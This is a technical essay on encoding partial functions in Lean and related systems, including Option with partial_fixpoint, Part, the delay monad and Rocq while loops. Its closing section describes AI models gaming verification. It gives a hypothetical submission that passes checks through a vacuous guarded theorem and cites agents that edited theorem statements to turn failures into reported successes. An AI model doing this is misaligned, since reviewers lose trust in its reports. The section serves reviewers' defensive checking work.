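    | call a b ha _ ih => rw [myFn, if_pos ha]; exact ih
  · intro h
    obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := Option.isSome_iff_exists.mp h
    refine myFn.partial_correctness (fun a b _ => Dom a b) ?_ a b r hr
    intro f ih a b r h
    split at h
    · next ha => exact Dom.call a b ha (ih _ _ _ h)
    · next ha => exact Dom.stop a b (by omega)
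```

The second half is a partial correctness proof whose motive is `Dom` itself: if a call returned, then its input is in the domain.

A domain predicate for `search` would hold if the current node passes the test, if the list ends there, or if the predicate holds for the next node. The value of `search` is `none` for both a two-node list and a two-node cycle when neither contains a match, but the predicate would hold only for the list.

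### Bove and Capretta's method

Predicates like `Dom` come from constructive type theory, which accepts only terminating programs. In *Modelling general recursion in type theory* (2005), Bove and Capretta define the predicate before the function. The function takes a proof of the predicate as an extra argument and recurses on the structure of that proof. The type theory accepts the function because each recursive call receives a smaller proof. The function's code stays close to the ordinary program.

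Nested recursion makes the domain predicate harder to define. In *Partial Recursive Functions in Martin-Löf Type Theory*, Setzer gives the example of a function with `f 0 = 0` and `f (n + 1) = f (f n)`. The input `n + 1` is in the domain if `n` and `f n` both are, so the predicate refers to the function. But the function also takes a proof of the predicate as an extra argument, so the two have to be defined simultaneously. Bove and Capretta point out in *Nested General Recursion and Partiality in Type Theory* that ordinary type theory does not allow this. Setzer shows how to use ordinary inductive definitions instead, though this requires extra bookkeeping.

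With `partial_fixpoint` this difficulty disappears, because the function exists before anyone defines the predicate. A domain predicate for `f91` can simply refer to the result of the inner call:

```lean
inductive F91Dom : Nat → Prop where
  | stop (n : Nat) : 100 < n → F91Dom n
  | call (n : Nat) : n ≤ 100 → F91Dom (n + 11) →
      (∀ m, f91 (n + 11) = some m → F91Dom m) → F91Dom n
```

### Isabelle's function package

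Krauss's function package for Isabelle also defines the function first, but it generates the domain predicate automatically. The package uses the recursive equation to build the set of all pairs of an input and its result. It defines the function by looking up the result in this set, and leaves the value unspecified for inputs that have no result. It then defines the domain by a rule that an input belongs if the arguments of all its recursive calls do, and proves the equation and an induction rule for inputs in the domain. For a search that returns the first zero of `f` from a starting point onwards, this induction rule is enough to prove that `f` is nonzero at every earlier position the search visited. The user can prove termination later, typically by giving a measure, and then drop the domain premises from the equation and the induction rule.

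The generated domain covers only the function's own recursive calls. Krauss gives the example of a non-recursive function `g` that calls `U`, a function that never terminates. The domain of `U` is empty, yet the domain of `g` contains every input. He accepts this because he introduced domains mainly to simplify partial correctness proofs, not to model execution exactly. A handwritten predicate in Lean has the same gap unless its author includes calls to other functions.

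When Krauss introduced the `Option` method, he compared it with his earlier package. The package produces a function with a plain result type, so people can write it in formulas as if it were total. If the function is partial, though, the domain premise stays in every equation. An `Option` result shows the partiality in the type and gives an equation without premises, but the programmer has to write the function with bind. *Extending the Calculus of Constructions with Tarski's fix-point theorem* contrasts the same two approaches, and adds an element to the result type instead of giving the function an extra argument that describes the domain.

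Isabelle's code generator needs equations without premises, but Lean's compiler doesn't, so `Option` doesn't have this advantage in Lean. Krauss thought only experience with concrete applications could show which approach was better.

### What the methods cost

| Method | Return types | What the prover supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Termination proof inside the definition | Any | A measure, and for nested recursion a result type with the facts the measure needs |
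| Exact result, as in `f91_spec_low` | `Option` | A formula for the result and a measure for the proof |
| Bound on the result, as in `f91_returns` | `Option` | A partial correctness theorem and a measure for the proof |
| Domain predicate in Lean | Any that `partial_fixpoint` accepts | The predicate, a proof that it holds for the inputs of interest, and often a check that it matches the program |

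All of these methods still require a mathematical argument that the program terminates. Postponing that argument helps most when it depends on the values the function returns, as in `f91` and unification, because partial correctness theorems about those values can then serve as lemmas.

Proving termination separately also helps when a function terminates on only some inputs and the programmer doesn't yet know which ones will matter. Krauss's example is an interpreter for a small language with `while` loops. It can't terminate on every program, but one may want to prove that it terminates on programs without such loops. A programmer could make the interpreter total by adding a test to its body and returning a dummy value when termination isn't assured. The programmer would then have to choose the test when defining the function, change the definition if the test turned out to be too strict,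 and run code that has nothing to do with interpreting programs. A separate termination theorem can be extended to more inputs later without changing the definition.

Postponing the proof only adds work for a simple countdown, because Lean finds the termination argument without help and the function returns a plain value from the start. `extrinsicFix` also defers the proof, but it provides no equation until the user has proved termination.

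### Termination without a time bound

The Lean Language Reference uses the Ackermann function to show nested recursion in `Option`. With the inner call on a line of its own, it is:

```lean
def ack (a b : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  match a, b with
  | 0, b => some (b + 1)
  | a + 1, 0 => ack a 1
  | a + 1, b + 1 => do
    let r ← ack (a + 1) b
    ack a r
partial_fixpoint
```

Lean accepts it without a termination proof, and a short induction shows afterwards that it is total:

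```lean
theorem ack_total (x y : Nat) : (ack x y).isSome := by
  induction x generalizing y with
  | zero => unfold ack; simp
  | succ x ihx =>
    induction y with
    | zero => unfold ack; simp [ihx]
    | succ y ihy =>
      obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := Option.isSome_iff_exists.mp ihy
      unfold ack
      simp [hm, ihx]
```

The outer induction is on the first argument and the inner one is on the second. In the last case, the inner call returns some number `m`. The outer call has a smaller first argument, so it also returns, no matter how large `m` is.

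That number can be very large. `ack 4 0` is 13 and `ack 4 1` is 65,533, but `ack 4 2` is 2^65536 − 3, which has 19,729 digits. The program builds its result by adding one at a time, so the number of calls is at least about the size of the result. It is far larger, since even `ack 4 1` takes about 2.86 billion calls. At a billion billion calls per second, computing `ack 4 2` would take more than 10^19,710 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. A real machine would run out of memory long before that, but `ack_total 4 2` is still a correct proof that the call returns.

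Ruling out such a run requires a theorem that bounds the number of steps. *A cost-aware logical framework* (2021) develops a type theory for this purpose, in which a recurrence for a program's cost can replace the accessibility predicate in Bove and Capretta's method. The argument that justifies the recursion then also describes the program's cost.

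## How do other encodings of partial functions compare?

`Option` with `partial_fixpoint` is one of several ways to represent a program that may not return. Others are Mathlib's `Part`, the delay monad, interaction trees, and a treatment of `while` loops in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. They differ in the value they give an endless call, in what a computer can run, and in how they express "the call returned `r`". A small search makes the comparison concrete. Starting at `n`, it looks for the first number that satisfies `p`:

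```lean
def findOpt (p : Nat → Bool) (n : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if p n then some n else findOpt p (n + 1)
partial_fixpoint
```

Its partial correctness theorem, which has the same short proof as `flipCoin_thm`, is:

```lean
∀ n r, findOpt p n = some r → p r = true
```

### Why Option needs classical logic

Capretta (2005), in *General Recursion via Coinductive Types*, rejected a type like `Option`, with one extra element for divergence. A program can always check whether a value of this type is the extra element. In a constructive type theory, where every function is an algorithm, a function that returned the extra element whenever a computation diverged would therefore decide whether the computation halts. No algorithm can do this for all programs, so the type cannot represent all recursive functions.

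Lean avoids the problem because the logical `findOpt` comes from the noncomputable `fix` and isn't an algorithm. But a compiled program can hang when it tests whether a nonterminating call is `none`, as `answer` did.

### Part and Part.fix

Mathlib's `Part` is an optional value that a program can't inspect in this way. It has two fields:

```lean
structure Part (α : Type u) where
  Dom : Prop
  get : Dom → α
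```

`Dom` is the proposition that the value is defined, and `get` turns a proof of `Dom` into the value. If a call never terminates, its `Dom` is false, so no such proof exists. The notation `r ∈ x` means that `x` is defined and equal to `r`.

*Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions* (Carneiro, 2018) introduced `Part` because a program that runs forever, unlike one that fails, cannot detect the problem. According to Mathlib's *Partial values of a type*, converting a `Part` to an `Option` requires a decision procedure for `Dom`. Classical logic supplies one for every proposition, which makes the two types equivalent, but Lean won't compile a function that uses this classical procedure. A version of `answer` for `Part` is therefore possible in a proof, but it can't be compiled into a program that hangs.

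A program can run `get` once someone has proved that the call returns. Carneiro designed his encoding so that functions are executable under this condition. Mathlib also has `unwrap`, which fetches the value without a proof and is labeled unsound.

`Part.fix` builds a recursive function from its functional:

```lean
def findF (p : Nat → Bool) (f : Nat → Part Nat) : Nat → Part Nat :=
  fun n => if p n then Part.some n else f (n + 1)

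def findPart (p : Nat → Bool) : Nat → Part Nat := Part.fix (findF p)
```

The partial correctness theorem is:

```lean
∀ n r, r ∈ findPart p n → p r = true
```

The construction uses the same approximations as `partial_fixpoint`. Mathlib's *Fixed point* defines stage `i` as the result of applying the functional `i` times to the function that is undefined everywhere. For a monotone functional, Mathlib's *Lawful fixed point operators* proves that `Part.fix` returns `r` on an input if and only if some finite stage does. The theorem about `findPart` then follows by ordinary induction on `i`. Stage 0 has no results, and a result of stage `i + 1` is either the current number, which satisfies `p`, or a result of stage `i`.

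Mathlib guarantees that `Part.fix` satisfies the recursive equation only for continuous functionals, whereas Lean's `fix` needs only monotonicity. For the earlier functional `H`, which is monotone but not continuous, `Part.fix` gives the limit of the finite stages, which isn't a fixpoint. The two operators agree on ordinary programs, because any result a program computes depends on finitely many recursive calls.

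### The delay monad

Capretta's own solution was to represent a computation as a delayed value, which is either `now a`, a finished result, or `later x`, one step followed by another delayed value `x`. A call that never terminates is an infinite sequence of `later` steps.

Mathlib has a version of this type, called `Computation`. An older edition of Mathlib's *Coinductive formalization of unbounded computations* represents a computation as an infinite sequence of optional values. Once an entry is `some a`, all later entries are `some a` too. The operation `think` adds one step of delay, and `corec` runs a loop whose body either finishes with `inl` or continues with `inr`:

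```lean
def findDelay (p : Nat → Bool) (n : Nat) : Computation Nat :=
  Computation.corec
    (fun k : Nat => if p k then Sum.inl k else Sum.inr (k + 1)) n
```

If 3 is the first number that satisfies `p`, then `findDelay p 0` is the sequence `none, none, none, some 3, some 3, ...`. If no number does, every entry is `none`. Here `none` means only "not yet". The theorem looks the same as for `Part`:

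```lean
∀ n r, r ∈ findDelay p n → p r = true
```

For a `Computation`, `r ∈ x` means that `some r` occurs somewhere in the sequence.

A computer can calculate any entry of the sequence in finite time, so it can run the search for a thousand steps and report whether the search has finished. If it hasn't, it might still finish later. *Normalization by Evaluation in the Delay Monad* (2014) explains that because termination is undecidable, there is no general way to decide whether a result will eventually follow a series of `later` steps. Mathlib's `run` keeps computing until it reaches a result, so it may loop forever.

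`corec` handles loops like this search, but not the nested calls in Breitner's `f91`. Nowak and Rusu (2023) note that Rocq's restrictions on functions that produce infinite data confine the direct approach to tail-recursive functions. Capretta handles nested recursion as well, by constructing fixpoints of continuous functionals. *What Monads Can and Cannot Do with a Few Extra Pages* (2023) also gives continuity as a condition for fixpoints in the ordinary delay monad. It also studies a guarded version, whose types track when data becomes available, so every function they allow is continuous.

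### Equality and the quotient

Starting the search at 1 instead of 0 also finds 3, but in one fewer step. `findOpt p 0` and `findOpt p 1` are both `some 3`, but `findDelay p 0` and `findDelay p 1` are different sequences. With `findDelay`, even the equation a programmer would write for the search needs an extra `think` on its right-hand side.

Usually people want to ignore this difference. Capretta defined a relation, now called weak bisimilarity, between computations that differ only by a finite number of steps. In Mathlib, `x ~ y` means that `x` and `y` either return the same result or both run forever. A proof can use this relation instead of equality, but must then show that each operation applied to the computations respects the relation. In *Partiality, Revisited*, Altenkirch, Danielsson and Kraus (2017) report that people call this work "setoid hell", where a setoid is a type paired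 with such a relation.

The obvious remedy is a quotient type, which makes related computations equal, but bind is hard to define on it. In the quotient, the next step of a program returns a whole class of related computations, and continuing requires choosing one member of the class. Because there is no way to tell in advance when the first computation will finish, the definition of bind would have to choose members for infinitely many stages at once. The axiom of countable choice permits this, and with it the quotient is a monad. Whether a monad structure exists without the axiom is an open problem, and Altenkirch and colleagues report that people believe the answer is no.

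Their alternative avoids countable choice by defining the type of partial values together with its order, instead of starting from sequences of steps. They build the type from finished results, `⊥`, and least upper bounds of increasing sequences, and make two values equal if each is below the other. Under countable choice, this type is equivalent to the quotient.

This problem does not arise in classical logic. *Partial Functions and Recursion in Univalent Type Theory* (2020) points out that every delayed value is then either a result after finitely many steps or an endless delay. Ignoring the number of steps leaves either a result or nothing, which is `Option`. Lean has an axiom of choice, so a Lean user who wants to ignore the steps gains nothing in proofs by building the quotient instead of using `Option`.

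### Interaction trees

The delay monad records only a computation's steps and its result, if any, so it can't describe how a server or an operating system interacts with its environment. Interaction trees add events for this, such as reading a line of input. Each node in the tree is a returned value, a silent step, or an event with one branch for every possible response. A tree with no events is a value in the delay monad.

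A call that never returns can therefore be an infinite series of silent steps, as in a stuck program, or an infinite series of requests and replies, as in a working server. A theorem about returned values holds vacuously for both, so a server's specification has to describe its events instead, for example by requiring that every reply match the request before it.

Interaction trees come from a Rocq library, and PolyFun, a Lean library, has a port of them. The page PolyFun's *Iterative monads* documents the operation behind its loops, `iterM`:

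```lean
iterM : (β → m (β ⊕ α)) → β → m α
```

This is the type of Lean's `repeatM`, and both use `inl` for "continue" and `inr` for "stop". But `repeatM` comes with an unfolding equation, while PolyFun's class contains only the operation and leaves its laws to later work. A proof about an arbitrary monad in the class therefore can't unfold the loop even once, because that requires facts about the particular monad.

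### While loops in Rocq

A common way to satisfy a termination checker is to add a fuel argument, a step limit that falls by one at each recursive call. The function returns `none` when the limit reaches 0, so it always terminates, and it is executable. But `none` may mean only that the limit was too low, so the caller has to guess a sufficient one.

Nowak and Rusu avoid guessing how much fuel a call needs by supplying infinite fuel. They first define a fuel-limited version, then add an infinite element to the natural numbers and take the value at infinity as the limit of the values at finite fuel. Rocq's `None` then stands for a call that never finishes, however much fuel it gets. The resulting function is the least fixpoint, as with Lean's `partial_fixpoint` and Isabelle's `partial_function`. By Capretta's argument, this function cannot in general be an algorithm, but the fuel-limited version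 still runs.

Nowak and Rusu's method requires the functional to be monotone and to preserve continuity in the fuel. If a candidate's value at infinite fuel is the limit of its values at finite fuel, the same must hold after applying the functional. They found preservation easier to prove than the continuity of the functional itself. The preservation proof for `while` loops took ten lines, whereas proving the successor function continuous on the extended natural numbers took hundreds. The two proofs are about different functions, so comparing their lengths doesn't measure how much work the method saves.

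Programs in their language take a state and return an optional pair of a result and a new state. In Lean's notation, their Hoare triple for a program `m` is:

```lean
∀ s s' a, P s → m s = some (a, s') → Q a s'
```

The rule for `while` loops requires an invariant but no measure. Lean's library has no such rule for ordinary loops, but `repeatOpt_partial` is one for `Option`.

Their example program counts the nodes of a linked list in memory. One theorem is that whenever the program terminates, its counter holds the length of the list. Length is defined inductively, so a list that loops back on itself has no length, and the theorem is vacuous for such a list.

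Their most general theorem about the program proves this. It covers every postcondition `P`, and its precondition is that `P` holds of the expected outcome for every length that the list has. If `P` is always false, the precondition becomes "the list has no length", and the theorem shows that the program never returns a result. This is the Rocq counterpart of proving `spin_never` with the motive `False`. A separate theorem proves that the program terminates if the list has a length, and gives the exact final state.

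### Step counts against simple equality

| Encoding | Value of an endless call | What a computer can run | "The call returned `r`" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Option` with `partial_fixpoint` | `none` | The program as written, which may hang | `x = some r` |
| `Part` | A value with a false `Dom` | `get`, given a proof that the call returns | `r ∈ x` |
| Delay monad | Infinitely many steps | Any finite number of steps | `r` appears after some number of steps |
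| Interaction tree | An infinite path of silent steps or events | Any finite number of steps, if something answers the events | A path ends in `r` |
| `while` in Rocq | `None` | The version with a fuel limit | `m s = Some (r, s')` |

For most proofs about results, `Option` is the simplest choice. Two calls with the same outcome are equal in the ordinary sense, so a proof can replace one with the other anywhere. But `Option` doesn't record the number of steps, and `none` stands for both failure and divergence unless the programmer adds a second layer or a separate constructor like `div` in Aeneas's `Result`.

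The delay monad keeps the number of steps a computation takes. Mathlib's `Results x r n` means that `x` returns `r` after exactly `n` steps, and for a search from 0 that finds `r`, `n` equals `r`. The encoding counts one step for each pass of the loop, however long `p` takes to evaluate.

Both `Option` and `Part` have limitations when we want to run two computations side by side, using an operation `x <|> y` that returns a result if either `x` or `y` does. With `Option`, we can prove in Lean that `spin 0 <|> some 1` equals `some 1`, but the compiled program runs `spin 0` first and hangs. For `Part`, Carneiro points out that the operation has no constructive definition. A program can't use a proof that one of the two is defined to determine which one to evaluate.

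`Computation` has such an operation. It runs both sides and returns the first result to arrive, so an endless `x` does no harm. But now the delays affect the answer:

```lean
pure 1 <|> think (pure 2)                  -- returns 1
think (think (pure 1)) <|> think (pure 2)  -- returns 2
```

Both left-hand computations return 1, so they are related by `~`, and the right-hand ones are identical. The combined results still differ, so a proof that treats related computations as equal can't use `<|>` without further conditions.

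### Vacuity in every encoding

Mathlib has a partial correctness statement for the delay monad, `x ~> a`, which means that if `x` terminates, its result is `a`. The computation `Computation.empty Nat` never terminates, so it satisfies both `~> 6` and `~> 7`, just as `stoppingTime 0` satisfied two contradictory claims in `Option`.

The argument doesn't depend on how an encoding represents results. Let `Returns x r` be any relation that expresses "`x` returned `r`":

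```lean
theorem holds_if_no_result {C R : Type} (Returns : C → R → Prop)
    (x : C) (hdiv : ∀ r, ¬ Returns x r) (Q : R → Prop) :
    ∀ r, Returns x r → Q r :=
  fun r h => (hdiv r h).elim
```

Replacing `Returns x r` with `x = some r` or `r ∈ x` gives the theorems about the three searches, and the Hoare triple in Rocq has the same form for each starting state. Conversely, if `x` satisfies every `Q`, it satisfies the `Q` that is always false, so it has no result. The vacuity thus comes from the form of the statement, an implication whose premise is that the call returned, so choosing another encoding does not remove it. Replacing that premise with a domain predicate just makes the theorem vacuous for inputs outside the domain instead.

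Without the premise, a statement can be false because the search never ends. One example is the claim that `findDelay p 0` returns a number satisfying `p` within 1,000 steps, which a computer can check by calculating a single entry of the sequence.

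## What should be checked before relying on such a theorem, above all in code written by AI models?

Someone who receives a Lean program with a correctness theorem usually checks that the file compiles, that it contains no `sorry` (a placeholder for a missing proof), and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. A partial correctness theorem can pass all three checks even if the program never returns on the inputs that matter. This is a practical concern with code written by AI models, because a model that has to satisfy Lean's termination check can get past it by adding `partial_fixpoint`.

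### A submission that passes the usual test

Suppose the task is to compute the square root of a natural number, rounded down, and to prove the program correct. A model submits this:

```lean
def rootFrom (n k : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if k * k = n then some k else rootFrom n (k + 1)
partial_fixpoint

def root (n : Nat) : Option Nat := rootFrom n 0

theorem rootFrom_square (n k r : Nat) :
    rootFrom n k = some r → r * r = n := by
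  apply rootFrom.partial_correctness n (fun _ r => r * r = n)
  intro f ih k r h
  split at h
  · next hk =>
    cases h
    exact hk
  · exact ih _ _ h

theorem root_correct (n r : Nat) (h : root n = some r) :
    r * r ≤ n ∧ n < (r + 1) * (r + 1) := by
  have hr := rootFrom_square n 0 r h
  have h1 : (r + 1) * (r + 1) = (r + 1) * r + (r + 1) :=
    Nat.mul_succ (r + 1) r
  have h2 : (r + 1) * r = r * r + r := Nat.succ_mul r r
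  omega
```

The program counts up from 0 and stops at a number whose square is exactly `n`. For 9 it returns 3. For 10 it should also return 3, but it goes past 3 and never stops. Of the numbers from 0 to 999,999, it returns only for the 1,000 perfect squares. Exactly one `r` satisfies the specification for each `n`, so the fault is in the program. Without the `partial_fixpoint` clause, Lean would have rejected `rootFrom`, because no measure decreases.

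The command `#print axioms root_correct` lists the axioms that the proof uses, directly or through other theorems. A `sorry` anywhere in that chain appears as `sorryAx`, and an axiom that the author added appears under its own name. Here the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms: `propext`, which makes equivalent propositions equal; `Quot.sound`, which concerns quotient types; and `Classical.choice`. The least-fixpoint construction uses choice, but so do many ordinary mathematical proofs, so its presence doesn't show that a program may run forever. The command doesn't list the important assumption, `root n = some r`, because it is a hypothesis of the theorem, not an axiom.

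Bugs in Lean itself are a separate danger. According to The Lean Language Reference, version 4.34.0 fixed three bugs that allowed a proof of `False` from specially crafted input. Two were in the kernel and one was in the runtime's reference counting, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three using the company's internal models. `root_correct` is a true theorem with a valid proof that exploits no such bug, so an independent proof checker would accept it too.

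### Reading the definitions and the statement

A reader can start by looking for `partial_fixpoint` in every definition that the theorem's statement depends on, including imported ones. The function named in the theorem, `root`, doesn't have the clause, but its helper `rootFrom` does. A small program can do this search by following the kernel's definitions and looking for `Lean.Order.fix`, the operator Lean uses to build these functions.

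This search can flag functions that always terminate, such as `f91`, which has the clause. Searching the source text also misses `while` loops, which can run forever without the clause. It also misses functions that terminate but return `none`. For example, a version of `root` that immediately returns `none` would satisfy the same theorem.

The statement itself shows whether `none` is acceptable. In `root_correct`, the guard is a hypothesis before the colon, which has the same effect as an arrow. It can take other forms, such as `∀ r ∈ root n, ...`, where membership means that `root n` equals `some r`, or a `match` whose `none` case is `True`. One test covers all of them, which is to replace the call with `none` and try to prove what is left:

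```lean
example (n r : Nat) (h : none = some r) :
    r * r ≤ n ∧ n < (r + 1) * (r + 1) := by
  cases h
```

The proof succeeds without mentioning `root`, so the theorem doesn't constrain calls whose value is `none`. The test can't show whether such calls occur, because it would give the same result for the same theorem about a correct program.

The reader should also compare the theorem's statement with the one they asked for. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on Lean verification tasks. In early runs, the agent built on Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes, so the researchers made their software restore the original text. Adding a hypothesis such as `root n = some r`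 is a small edit of this kind that turns a total correctness theorem into a partial one.

### Proving that calls return, or that they don't

If the statement allows `none`, the next step is to try to prove that the function never returns on the inputs of interest. The motive `False` isn't suitable here because `root` does return on some inputs. But the submission's own lemma implies that every result is an exact square root, which is enough:

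```lean
theorem root_none (n : Nat) (hn : ∀ r, r * r ≠ n) :
    root n = none := by
  cases h : root n with
  | none => rfl
  | some r => exact absurd (rootFrom_square n 0 r h) (hn r)
```

This answers the question for every number that isn't a perfect square. A failed attempt leaves the question open, because the reviewer may have chosen too weak a motive, as in the first attempt at `detour`, or the question may be as hard as the Collatz problem.

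It is often better to make the author prove that a result exists. For this task, the theorem to demand is:

```lean
∀ n, ∃ r, root n = some r ∧ r * r ≤ n ∧ n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
```

A contract with the case `none => False` imposes the same requirement, and the submission fails it because `root 2` is `none`. The model has to repair the program, for example by replacing the test `k * k = n` with `n < (k + 1) * (k + 1)`. The search then continues only while the next square is at most `n`, so `n - k` decreases at each call. With `n - k` as the termination measure, the program no longer needs `partial_fixpoint` and can return a plain `Nat`.

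An existence theorem can still hold for a program that hangs, as it did for `stuck`. So can an unguarded theorem about a program that supplies a default value:

```lean
def rootOrZero (n : Nat) : Nat := (root n).getD 0

theorem rootOrZero_le (n : Nat) :
    rootOrZero n * rootOrZero n ≤ n := by
  unfold rootOrZero
  cases h : root n with
  | none => simp
  | some r =>
    have hr := rootFrom_square n 0 r h
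    simp [hr]
```

This theorem has no guard and holds for every `n`. In the logic, `rootOrZero 2` is 0, but the compiled program never returns. The full specification would expose the fault, since 0 isn't the rounded root of 2. But a weaker specification, requiring only a number whose square is at most `n`, could still be fully proved even though the program hangs.

According to The Lean Language Reference, unsafe code can also replace a function's compiled implementation while the kernel keeps using the original definition. This doesn't make the logic unsound, but a faulty replacement can make the program behave differently from the function in the theorem.

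### Running the program under a time limit

Running the program is the only one of these checks that tests the compiled code. Both `root 2` and `rootOrZero 2` exceed any time limit, even though `rootOrZero` has an unguarded theorem about all inputs. Something outside the program, such as the operating system, should enforce the limit, because a program stuck in a loop can't stop itself.

The submission returns the right answer on 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, which are natural test cases for a square root, but any number that isn't a perfect square would reveal the fault. A few random numbers are therefore a better test here than a few perfect squares.

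A timeout doesn't prove that a program is stuck. The repaired search needs about a billion calls to find the root of 10^18. At a hundred million calls per second that takes ten seconds, so a limit of one second would reject a correct program. After a timeout, a reviewer can try to prove from the definitions that the call returns or that it doesn't.

### How benchmarks treat termination

Several benchmarks measure how well AI models write verified Lean programs. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts 161 programming problems from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. The model has to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by people, then write a program and prove that it meets the hidden specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has 189 tasks that test code, specifications and proofs separately or together. *A benchmark for vericoding*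 (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications in three languages, 7,141 of them in Lean. The model has to write a program with a proof for each one.

| Benchmark | Type of the result | How it evaluates a solution |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | Plain in most published examples, `Option` in some tasks | Lean must accept the file, with no `sorry` |
| VERINA | Plain in the published example | Tests for the code; Lean's check for the proof, with no placeholders |
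| Vericoding benchmark | Plain in the published example | A screen for ways of bypassing verification, Lean's check, and unit tests for some tasks |

CLEVER's specifications have an explicit clause for termination. Each one ends with a line of this form, under the comment "program termination":

```lean
∃ result, implementation xs = result ∧ spec result
```

In Lean's logic, the first half adds nothing, because every function has a value at every argument:

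```lean
example {α : Type} (x : α) (spec : α → Prop) :
    (∃ result, x = result ∧ spec result) ↔ spec x := by simp
```

The clause therefore can't distinguish a program that stops from one that doesn't. Lean normally guarantees termination by checking the recursive definition, but `partial_fixpoint` avoids that check. Testing that the code compiles and contains no `sorry` doesn't rule out `partial_fixpoint` or `partial`. A model would gain little from `partial`, though, because a proof can't use the definition of a function marked that way.

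A specification without a guard still offers some protection when the program returns a plain value, because the logical value of an endless call is then usually unknown. The protection is weaker when the program returns an `Option`. In CLEVER's problem 103, for example, the program should return a binary string for valid input and `none` for invalid input. If it ran forever on invalid input, its logical value would be `none`, as the specification requires.

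VERINA also scores generated code by running it on test cases, so a program that hangs on one of them can't pass. The median task has five tests with valid inputs and outputs. Bursuc and colleagues hide their unit tests from the model and run them after the proof passes. Thakur and colleagues also use example tests, but exclude them from their main score because tests cover only some inputs.

Requiring total correctness can make a task infeasible. Sosso and colleagues judged four CLEVER entries infeasible, two of them because they depend on open mathematical questions. One asks for a program that follows the Collatz rule, and the other for prime Fibonacci numbers, of which there may be only finitely many. Proving a guarded theorem about an `Option`-valued search would avoid both questions, and this is a legitimate use of `partial_fixpoint` as long as the statement makes the guard clear.

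Newer work extends these tasks to loops and to other languages. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compares Lean with Dafny and Verus, two verifiers that rely more on automatic provers. A model can write a `while` loop in those two languages, whereas the Lean version uses a recursive definition. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) translates VERINA and CLEVER into imperative programs for Velvet, the verifier inside Lean, and accounts for termination measures. In its example, GPT-5 supplies the measure `n - i` for a loop that counts `i` up to `n`.

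Their agents could also prove that a VERINA specification was impossible to satisfy, meaning that some valid input has no acceptable output. In the main comparison, one model proved this for 11 specifications and every other model for 12. With a guard on the result, a program could solve each of these impossible tasks by never returning on the problematic inputs.

### Measured rates of misleading proofs

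Models have become much better at producing proofs that Lean accepts. In 2025, the best systems that Thakur and colleagues tested completed one of CLEVER's 161 problems from start to finish. A year later, an agent that Sosso and colleagues built on Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59, though it had more time per problem and better tools. On VERINA, OpenAI's o3 proved 4.9% of tasks in one attempt in the original evaluation. Gloeckle and colleagues' best agent later solved 74.1% of the translated tasks, a figure that includes proofs that a specification was impossible.

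Some proofs accepted in the CLEVER benchmark establish less than intended. Sosso and colleagues had three agents attempt every entry, then examined where the agents' specifications disagreed with the hidden ones. They found faults in 80 of the 161 hidden specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. In 12 problems, missing parentheses changed the specification's meaning, sometimes making a condition always true. In three others, one alternative was trivially satisfied.

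The agents often proved programs correct against these faulty specifications. The Claude agent did so for 34 of the 81 entries with a flawed specification or helper function. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 entries whose fault made the specification weaker, and on 21 of the other 64. This may be because weaker statements are easier to prove, but the comparison was exploratory and inferred from each fault's type whether it weakened the specification.

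CLEVER's test for equivalent specifications can also pass vacuously. It counts two specifications as equivalent if the same programs satisfy both on all inputs. If no program can satisfy either one, they pass regardless of what they require. The Claude agent proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably satisfies each one.

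Gloeckle and colleagues measured another way a proved program can fail to meet its task. Their tasks called for imperative programs, but models could wrap an ordinary functional solution in imperative syntax. In one experiment, GPT-5 solved 75.1% of VERINA's tasks without a check for this, and 51.9% when a second model was added to reject such solutions.

There is little evidence on termination itself. Sosso and colleagues found seven faults in the Claude agent's programs, across five problems, and three of them came from a fixed step limit that was too low for some inputs. One program stopped after 200 rounds of Newton's method for finding roots. When the limit is too low, the program returns a wrong answer, so the correctness proof fails and exposes the fault. Sosso and colleagues list unbounded recursion as one possible fix. If a model made that change with `partial_fixpoint` and an `Option`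 result, a guarded theorem could hold even if the program never finished on some inputs.

No published study appears to measure how often AI models use `partial_fixpoint`, or how often their verified Lean programs fail to terminate. Anyone who has existing solutions could easily count the uses of `partial_fixpoint` in them, but the public records from Sosso and colleagues' audit have cryptographic hashes in place of the generated programs and proofs, to keep solutions out of future training data. The researchers provide the full records on request.
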